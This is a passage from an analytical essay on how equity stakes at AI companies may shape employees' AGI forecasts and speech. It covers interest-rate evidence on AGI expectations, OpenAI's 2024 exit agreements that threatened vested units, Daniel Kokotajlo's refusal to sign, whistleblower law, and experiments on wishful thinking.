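### What interest rates suggest about buyers' beliefs

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks at real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, instead of share prices. It gives four reasons to distrust share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless. The company that builds AGI might have promised its profits away, or a government might seize them. That company might not be on the stock market. Fast growth would raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Two of these reasons have weakened since 2023, because OpenAI has removed its cap on investors' returns and Anthropic has listed its shares.

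Their argument about interest rates starts from how people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2035 has little reason to put money aside now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has even less. If many people think either way, fewer are willing to lend, and borrowers must offer higher rates. Fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth therefore push interest rates in the same direction, although they pull share prices in opposite directions. The textbook version, called the Ramsey rule, can be extended to include extinction:

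real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth rate

Here θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues estimate θ at about 0.5 on average, though they put little weight on the exact number. They define the good form of transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. On that estimate, investors who were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% would demand rates about 15 percentage points higher. This extrapolates far beyond the ordinary conditions in which the relationship was measured, and even in those conditions expected growth explained between 1% and 27% of the variation in rates.

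In January 2023, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were making an enormous mistake. In March 2026, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within its historical range. He thought this showed that investors did not confidently expect 30% economic growth soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% or 3%. He also thought AI companies could keep growing very fast without an explosion in economic growth, much as technology companies did in the late 1990s.

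His conclusion is about 30% growth, which is a more extreme outcome than AGI. Slow adoption, regulation or a shortage of electricity could keep growth far below that level even after AGI arrives. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against such growth without showing that buyers of AI shares expect AGI to be far away.

One objection is that nobody profits by correcting the interest rate, whereas a trader who spots an underpriced stock can buy it and profit when others catch on. A reader of an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that no firm pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. An investor who expects extinction or extreme abundance has the same problem as the employee who values her $300 share at $92, because the bet pays out when money is no use. Such an investor will spend more, but a few people doing so will hardly move the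 rate.

Other economists question whether growth has to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that if growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, people may save to afford treatments or pleasures that don't exist yet. Maresca's 2025 model predicted that belief in transformative AI would push rates up, but in his newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer expected long-run growth of about 7% from technology companies' spending on AI, but calculate that this growth would raise the safe rate by only about half a percentage point because it is so uncertain.

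The most direct evidence also goes against the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied yields, or interest rates, on US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth, yields should rise. Instead, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

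Under the stricter of Andrews and Farboodi's two statistical tests, the fall around the 17 releases is significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release but not over 30. The reason for the fall is also unclear. A simple model implies that each release made investors expect lower growth or a smaller chance of doom or bliss, by amounts that Andrews and Farboodi call surprisingly large. They also consider other explanations, including the possibility that AI enriches wealthy people who save most of their gains and so push rates down, but they can't tell from their data which is right. They found no clear reaction in the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several AI companies use, even around the releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier.

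This leaves an employee a good deal of room to disagree with the market about AGI. Interest rates are some evidence that buyers don't expect an economic explosion soon, but they don't show whether those buyers put the chance of AGI within five years at 5% or 40%. If she trusts her own forecast more than the market's, she can keep her shares and hope that the money will still be useful if she is right.

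### Pressure on dates and pressure on danger

In the original example, an extra percentage point on the chance of early AGI is worth $2.50 to the employee for each share she plans to keep. It is worth $1 if money is half as useful after AGI, and 70 cents if money also becomes worthless in a fifth of those outcomes. If competition also reduces the value of a share after AGI to $80, the extra point costs her 18 cents. So her shares could make her want AGI to arrive early or late, depending on her views about competition and the future usefulness of money. If she plans to sell before AGI, she usually gains when buyers expect it early, but not if her company is likely to lose the race to build it.

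In this model, a greater danger that money will be worthless never makes a share worth more to her, whatever she expects about when AGI arrives. If money is worthless in two-fifths of the outcomes with early AGI instead of one-fifth, the share's value to her falls from $92 to $74. The size of the drop depends on the other assumptions.

Her statements about danger also have financial consequences. Suppose a risk evaluator reports a problem serious enough to stop the company's next model for a year. Lost sales reduce the value in both outcomes by a fifth, to $240 and $40, and the delay leads buyers to halve their estimate of the chance of AGI within five years, to 10%. The price falls from $100 to $60. Even buyers who thought the pause would not delay AGI would pay only $80.

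A real company could still sell its older models during a pause, but some of its bills wouldn't shrink. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available. Three months of those payments would be more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. NDTV Profit reports that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default.

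The evaluator also has more influence over a pause than over market beliefs about AGI. Buyers can read hundreds of forecasts, so one more employee predicting AGI in 2030 will barely change the share price. But only a few people may have tested a new model before its release, and a report from one of them could delay it. Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get them wrong.

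Warnings of danger don't always hurt a share price, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares were nevertheless 46% above their listing price by 3 December. Companies commonly publish long lists of risks before a listing, and investors may have largely ignored this one. A general warning doesn't stop any particular model from going on sale, so it costs shareholders far less than a failed safety test might.

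The effect of a pause on share value also depends on who pauses. If every company stops for a year, this one keeps its place in the race. If it stops alone, a rival may win, and this company's shares could be worth $20. Equity therefore gives staff a stronger reason to oppose a pause by their company alone than an industry-wide pause. This fits Zvi's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic supports slowing down only if the rest of the industry does too. However, a company with no shareholders might also doubt that stopping alone would make anyone safer.

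The evaluator would also suffer in a catastrophe, which gives her a selfish reason to get the answer right, but that reason may be too weak. Suppose she owns 3,600 shares, and the pause that lowers the price from $100 to $60 would remove a one-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies. The pause would cost her $144,000. If she considered only her own money and survival, she would have to value her life at more than $1.44 billion to prefer the pause, yet the pause would save an average of 800,000 lives in a world of eight billion people.

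## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

An employee who warns about danger can lose money if the warning lowers the company's share price. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel all the vested profit participation units (PPUs) of anyone who refused, even if nothing they said affected the company's valuation.

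### How the terms worked

A separate holding company handled OpenAI's employee equity. Sam Altman signed its incorporation papers on 10 April 2023 as OpenAI's chief executive, and Vox obtained and published them in May 2024. Under these papers, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost her vested units. OpenAI could reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". It also had complete discretion over who could sell units in a tender offer.

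A general release is normally a promise not to sue a former employer over anything that happened in the job, and employers often offer extra severance pay in return. OpenAI's release also included a non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, had seen the agreement. She wrote, in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, that it forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Former employees could lose their vested units if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the agreement.

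Signing therefore didn't make the units safe. Suppose a researcher leaves with units worth $1 million and signs. Two years later the units are worth $3 million, and a journalist asks her whether OpenAI tests its models properly. If she honestly answers "no", she could lose the $3 million. She has more to lose by criticising the company as it does better.

Several executives signed the documents that put these terms into effect.

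| Document | Signed by | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers of the holding company | Sam Altman, chief executive | Gave OpenAI power to cancel vested units and to decide who could sell |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Told the leaver to sign a release within 60 days to keep her units |
| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Bound her to silence in return for units she had already earned |

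Each side of a contract normally gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration, but in the last document OpenAI offered only to let departing employees keep equity that was already theirs. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might have refused to uphold the terms, but employees would have had to risk losing their units to find out.

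She also had little time to get advice. The incorporation papers allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect his equity and that "we're just doing things by the book".

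Vox reports that most former employees gave in. One declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer, after which OpenAI changed its threat. If he didn't sign, the company wrote, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could then still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity, but exclusion could hurt him almost as much as cancellation, because a former employee shut out of every tender offer would own units he couldn't sell.

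The secrecy term made the silence misleading to outsiders. If ten safety researchers leave in a year, six of them think the company is reckless, and only one of those six refuses to sign, the public hears from one critic. Anyone who didn't know about the agreement would reasonably conclude that about one in ten of those who left was alarmed.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose work included forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a *New York Times* story in NZ Herald. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

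Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that his units were hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, including the units. He later told the *New York Times* that they were worth roughly $1.7 million. On those figures, the family would have had at most about $300,000 without them. *TIME* puts the units' value at approximately $2 million.

Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that when he refused to sign, he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little afraid of media attention. In effect, he was willing to give up about $1.7 million to keep that option. Another user wondered whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Someone else replied that promising not to criticise the company ought to disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, especially in policy, where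 Kokotajlo might well end up.

Other people signed for reasons that had little to do with their views on AI. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that several friends had signed on their last day without reading everything. The threat to their equity was near the top of the paperwork, and the promise not to criticise came a couple of pages later. He didn't know whether such terms were standard in the industry. He and his wife also took seriously the argument that he should sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company probably wouldn't dare to sue. He guessed that this argument had convinced many others.

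Kokotajlo also considered his AGI timeline. He expected some kind of superintelligence to transform the world by about the end of the decade, and asked himself whether he would be glad of the extra money afterwards. He added that two years at OpenAI had left his family comfortable, so the loss would hardly change how they lived.

His reasoning suggests that the threat worked less well on people who expected AGI soon. Suppose two researchers are equally worried about OpenAI's conduct and hold the same number of units. One expects AGI in 2027 and doubts that money will matter much afterwards. The other expects it in 2045 and has a mortgage to pay until then. The second has a stronger reason to sign, so critics who remain free to speak would tend to have shorter timelines than those who signed. This selection effect would shape what the public hears even if nobody's forecast changed. But Kokotajlo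 gave his timeline as only one of several reasons, and very few people are known to have refused, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

### What OpenAI said and what its executives had signed

Piper's first report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), appeared on 17 May. OpenAI's safety work was already in the news because Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its team on long-term AI risk, had announced they were leaving, and the company was disbanding the team. On the day of Piper's report, Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. The exit terms did not silence everyone who left, though it is unclear whether Leike had signed them.

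Altman replied on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never taken any back and never would, even from people who didn't sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. Getahun also reports, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, that Altman said he had been unaware of the provision.

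Altman added that the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and he invited any worried former employee who had signed an old agreement to contact him. A participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out to Kokotajlo that this offer did not mention people who had refused to sign. Kwon told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

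On 22 May Vox published its second report, which included the documents. The signature page of the incorporation papers had three signatures, all Altman's. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused. Business Insider compared the signed papers with Altman's claim that he had not known about the clauses, and Gizmodo wrote that the papers suggested he had.

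The signatures do not fully prove that. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and Altman may not have read this one closely. Or he may have known that OpenAI could take former employees' units, but not that staff were using this power to pressure people who were leaving. Either way, he had approved the terms that gave OpenAI that power. Kwon's account is harder to accept because the separation letter he signed stated the condition in a single plain sentence that a reader could hardly miss.

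On 23 May, OpenAI changed course and wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and stop enforcing existing non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. CNBC and Bloomberg saw the message.

The release applied "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee. Companies often agree to mutual terms when they settle a dispute or part with someone senior, so the exception may have covered some of the people with the most to say. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, but OpenAI gave no number.

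The message also didn't settle whether OpenAI could exclude former employees from tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. Piper wanted a firm commitment that OpenAI would not exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company, but it had not made one. Former employees did sell in the October 2025 tender offer, which is reassuring, although press reports do not name the sellers or show whether any were critics.

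### Whether anyone lost their units

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, and the press reports contain no case in which it did. Kokotajlo appears to have kept his. According to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he confirmed this in May 2024, which is consistent with the company's message to former staff that month.

Some accounts give the impression that he lost the equity. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez said when introducing him in 2025 that his refusal had "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity". The *New York Times* wrote more carefully that he had been prepared to forfeit it. He believed when he refused that he was losing the units, so his decision shows how much he valued being able to speak, even if OpenAI later let him keep them.

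Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher who left OpenAI that spring, may actually have lost money. Kokotajlo told Patel that, as he understood it, Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year, had no vested equity, and refused OpenAI's offer to let some of it vest if he signed. Neither Kokotajlo nor Patel was certain what had happened. If the account is right, OpenAI's promise about vested units would not have helped Aschenbrenner, because he had none.

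The lack of cancellations is weak evidence about whether the threat worked. If everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company never has to carry it out. There would also be no cancellations if nobody took the threat seriously, but most people did sign, and the company's emails reminded them of what they could lose.

A similar threat would involve much larger sums today. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024 and $852 billion at its August 2026 buyback. The value of individual holdings rose by a smaller multiple, but someone who left in 2024 with units worth $1.7 million and kept them could have several times that amount at risk.

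### From an open letter to whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Kokotajlo helped organise it. Four other former employees, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, also signed by name. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. One current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed.

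The letter asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with equity that staff had already earned. It also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns and a "culture of open criticism". According to TIME, the letter argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies causing them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous integrity hotline.

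The release may have freed people to speak, but other events could also explain the letter's timing. The dispute had embarrassed OpenAI and made journalists eager to listen, and two prominent safety researchers had just left. Some of the signers might have spoken out without a release.

The signers still could not give all their evidence because they, like Kokotajlo, remained bound by the ordinary confidentiality terms they had accepted when they were hired. Platformer titled its article about them *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

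Ordinary whistleblower law would not have helped most of them. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented the group without charge, told the *New York Times* that such laws typically protect people who report something illegal. A company can legally release a dangerous model or rush development without adequate precautions, and a researcher who reports it may then have no whistleblower protection.

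In a complaint that became public in July 2024, some OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's agreements with staff. Securities law forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for such reports, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC had announced no action against the company by the end of 2025. Even if the complaint had succeeded, it would have protected only reports to a regulator about securities violations, which do not normally include opinions about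 AGI.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and was removing them. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

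Kokotajlo drew the same distinction when he spoke to Patel, saying that companies commonly offer departing employees a bonus for their silence but that threatening what they had already earned was unusual. Someone who refuses Anthropic's severance loses nothing she already had, while an OpenAI employee who refused to sign could lose most of her wealth. Under both arrangements, the company still pays for former employees' silence. One participant in the LessWrong thread argued that a person who has signed a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably not hold any position in which others might mistake her silence for approval.

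In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, again represented by Lessig, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to change its structure. Todor Markov, who by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Altman had publicly denied knowing about the equity provision. The case did not settle the disagreement, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

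The former employees were nevertheless criticising OpenAI under their own names, which the old agreement would have forbidden. Two watchdog groups used insider accounts, legal documents and press coverage to compile "The OpenAI Files", a collection of concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025).

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, now protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken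 SB 53's other rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53 therefore protects a risk evaluator who thinks her company is about to release a catastrophically dangerous model if she takes her evidence to the attorney general, but not if she takes it to a newspaper. A colleague in sales or ordinary product research does not qualify for this protection, even if he sees the same test results.

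Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell the federal government about AI security failures or serious dangers, and employers could not use a contract to make them waive that protection. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

Kokotajlo told Patel that during his own dispute he had been far more afraid than he needed to be, above all of accidentally breaking the law. He thought some people would tell the government about a dangerous secret project if it were legal to do so, even without protection from retaliation. He discussed whistleblower protections at greater length with the policy analyst Dean Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

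### Which AGI forecasts the terms would have silenced

The exit agreements are direct evidence that an AI company used equity to restrain what people said. They banned criticism of OpenAI, and whether a statement about AGI counts as criticism depends mostly on what the person says besides the predicted date. The table applies this ban, and the separate duty of confidentiality, to invented statements by a former employee. A lawyer with the full contracts might judge some of them differently.

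| Statement | Criticises OpenAI? | Reveals confidential information? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2027." | No | No |
| "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and OpenAI isn't ready." | Yes | Probably not |
| "OpenAI exaggerates how close it is to AGI." | Yes | Probably not |
| "I expect AGI sooner since I saw an unreleased model's results." | No | Probably |
| "Managers ignored an internal forecast of AGI by 2027." | Yes | Probably |

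The ban on disparagement would have let a former employee predict that AGI would arrive soon, but not say that OpenAI was unprepared for it. Kokotajlo wrote in his farewell email, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready". If he had signed the agreement, he could probably have repeated the first half of that sentence in public but not the second.

The agreements would also have constrained sceptics. A former employee who thought AGI was decades away could say so in general terms, but she would be criticising the company if she explained that OpenAI's methods wouldn't get there or that its claims misled investors, while an optimist could freely praise those methods. Among people who had signed, the forecasts that came with reasons would therefore have leaned towards early dates and good prospects for the company, even if private views were evenly divided.

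In July 2026, Andrew Ho publicly advised former colleagues to sell their shares, which is the kind of speech such terms could have suppressed. His posts reached hundreds of thousands of people, according to Fortune (2026). Under the 2023 terms, he would have had to weigh each post against the risk of losing his roughly $700,000 in unsold shares. This single case can't show how many sceptics kept quiet in earlier years.

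People may also have avoided statements that the contract allowed. One participant in the LessWrong thread had met many people under confidentiality agreements who found the legal limits so hard to judge that they shared almost nothing about the company. Someone with most of her wealth at risk may turn down an interview because saying "AGI by 2027" could lead to a follow-up question that she can't safely answer, and the public then wouldn't hear her forecast either.

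None of this shows what former employees believed. Many of those who signed learned about the terms only on their last day, or never noticed them, so the terms can hardly have shaped the forecasts they had made while working there. Owning the units might separately have influenced those forecasts, but the exit documents contain no evidence of that. Kokotajlo owned a great many units and still gave a high estimate of the danger, but he is a poor test of whether equity makes people complacent, since we know about him only because he was willing to give his up.

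The end of the non-disparagement terms also did little to help people justify forecasts based on secret evidence. Another participant in the LessWrong thread noted that trade secrets can prevent people from explaining their surprising timelines. A former employee may tell a committee that she expects AGI in 2028 because of an experiment she saw but cannot describe, so the committee has only her word for it. If she still owns shares, its members will probably wonder whether the date comes from the experiment or from the shares.

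## What experiments and markets show about stakes and beliefs

OpenAI's exit agreements restrained what people said. Most research on whether a stake also changes what people believe comes from outside AI. In the most useful experiments, researchers decide at random who will profit from which outcome, so people can't choose the side they already believe in. The researchers also pay for accurate answers, which gives people a reason to report what they really think.

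### Taking a side in a lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had students play the two sides in a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. The students read the case file, predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for a close prediction, and then tried to agree on a settlement. In the version published as *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some students learned their side before reading the file and others learned it afterwards.

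When participants learned their side before reading the evidence, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned it after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same money at stake when they made their predictions, so most of the $18,500 gap came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind.

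Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, points out that this could have happened without motivated belief, because students preparing to bargain may have concentrated on the arguments for their own side and then based their predictions on what they remembered best. An employee who spends her days explaining why a model is safe could form a one-sided view in the same way, even if her employer paid her only in cash.

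Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the original experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a simulated injury case to 468 students from twelve US law schools, treat self-serving judgement as an established average tendency among lawyers and law students, and ask which of them are most prone to it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff reduced the bias by asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case. But the participants in these studies were mostly students with small sums at stake, and they had been on their side of the argument for a very short time.

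### Forecasting a price you want to rise

Mayraz designed an experiment in which participants did not have to argue for a side. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict each price at a later date. Students in the role of farmers earned more if the price turned out high, and students in the role of bakers earned more if it turned out low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

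The farmers' forecasts were £452 higher than the bakers' on average, a little under 4% of the range within which the price could fall. That figure excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards to deliberately shading their forecasts. With them included, the gap was £390.

The gap was much larger when a chart was hard to read, at £635 on the six charts that left students least confident and £269 on the other six. Paying more for accuracy didn't shrink the gap, which was £298 when the largest possible bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5. That increase could easily be due to chance.

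Mayraz used these numbers to compare two theories. In a model by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, people balance the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the cost of being wrong. In his own model they do no such balancing, and hope affects the belief whatever it costs. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the two models predict:

Balancing model: shift in forecast = hopefulness × stake × variance ÷ reward for accuracy

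Mayraz's model: shift in forecast = hopefulness × stake × variance

In both models the shift is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation, which measures the spread of her uncertainty, therefore makes the shift four times as large. The models differ in their predictions about paying for accuracy. The balancing model predicts that a bonus five times as large will cut the bias to a fifth, but the data are inconsistent with that.

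In Mayraz's model, a stake in a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds a person assigns to the outcome she wants. If her stake multiplies the odds by 1.5, an estimate that would have been 50% becomes 60%, and one that would have been 99% becomes 99.3%. The same stake changes her estimate substantially when the evidence leaves the question open, but hardly at all when the question is nearly settled.

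I would like to lean harder on this experiment than its record allows.

The stakes were small, at £1 for each £1,000 of price. Halving them roughly halved the gap, but too few students took part in those sessions to rule out chance. Mayraz tested no larger change in stakes. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later team failed to replicate the result and found apparent pessimism instead.

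Hedging could explain some of that pessimism. A farmer who dislikes risk has a reason to forecast a low price, because if the price is low, the accuracy bonus makes up for part of what she loses on her wheat. Her stated forecast is then gloomier than her belief. Hedging would also have narrowed the gap Mayraz measured, so the true gap in his students' beliefs may have been wider than £452.

### Fear of a loss

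Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found so little wishful thinking because they offered people gains, whereas people deceive themselves out of fear. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants. In most of the experiments, a striped pattern flashed on a screen and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money regardless of the participant's answer, so the best strategy was to report the pattern as accurately as possible.

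People were less accurate at recognising threatening patterns than harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | What was at stake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
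| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Gain of £0.50 | About −5 |

On average, participants in the first four experiments identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. This gap also depended on ambiguity. In the first experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest.

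The fifth experiment is the most direct test of their suspicion. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups faced the same distribution of earnings, but only those who could lose money showed wishful thinking. The other group leaned slightly towards pessimism. Among its members who said they enjoyed risk, this lean was small and statistically insignificant, as would be expected if the pessimism came from hedging.

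Higher pay for accuracy mostly failed to reduce wishful thinking, except when it led people to collect better evidence. In the second experiment, Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus from 10p to £8, and the gap was 16.6 points at the low bonus and 17.0 at the high one. Participants tried harder for the higher bonus, taking longer and reporting more concentration, but the pattern had already vanished, so they could not study it for longer. In the dot task, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so participants could count them. The higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted, and those who always counted showed no significant bias.

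Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the reverse. A person's bias in one half of the trials had a correlation of about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. The average bias is therefore a poor guide to any particular person's bias. Engelmann and colleagues also warn that the size of the effect varies so much with the setting that it is unlikely to predict the outcome in a specific application.

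### When people judge news fairly

Some experiments give people a financial stake and find no bias. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) used two virtual urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. The computer picked an urn, and participants knew the chance that it had picked each one. They saw five balls drawn from it, one at a time with replacement, and after each draw stated how likely it was to be the mostly blue urn. Both urns paid the same for some participants, but for others one urn paid a larger bonus, which made some draws good news and others bad.

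Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence gives the correct answer to this problem. Someone who starts at 50% should say 62.5% after one blue ball and 37.5% after one red. Barron's participants came close to the correct answers on average. They did not respond more strongly to good news than to bad, even after he corrected their answers for hedging. Individuals made many kinds of errors, but he found no sizeable group who systematically favoured good news.

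The most obvious difference from the wheat charts is that Barron told participants how strong each piece of evidence was. A blue ball raised the odds by a factor of 5/3, so a participant who wanted to give it more weight had to ignore a number she had just read. A wheat chart leaves people to decide both what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. The extra money in Barron's experiment was also a bonus, whereas Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking only when people faced losses.

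These explanations are reasonable, but they are guesses, because the experiments differ in many other ways and Barron did not set out to isolate which difference matters. One result fits them badly. In *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009), traders exchanged securities worth the sum of two random numbers, and each trader knew one of the numbers. Although this forecasting task was very simple and objective, prices and beliefs after trading were higher when the traders all started with holdings that gained from a high value than when they all started with positions that gained from a low one.

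Seybert's explanation is that people bet more heavily on what they want, and others mistake those bets for information. If I see you buying eagerly, I assume you know that the hidden number is high. Trading therefore made the bias worse instead of correcting it. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who sees her colleagues turn down a tender offer may conclude that they have seen promising results, when they are only hopeful. She may then change her own forecast, even if owning shares would never have changed it.

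### What owners learn from news

Forecasters in these experiments had a stake in an outcome, but they didn't own anything in the ordinary sense. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) studied ownership itself in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*. They found that owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news, a pattern that the usual suspicion about shareholders does not predict.

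*Three Essays on Financial Decision-Making* (Hirshman, 2020) describes the design. Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, spent their starting money on three of six goods that looked identical, so the choice of which to own was as good as random. Each good had its own fixed chance of going up in price in any round, which participants weren't told. Over 15 rounds, they watched all six prices and estimated each good's chance of rising, with a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen estimate was close.

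People's estimates were close to what Bayes' rule recommends when they didn't own a good, but they gave too much weight to its latest price changes when they did. Hartzmark and colleagues argue that motivated belief can't explain this, because it would lead owners to play down bad news, whereas these owners gave it too much weight.

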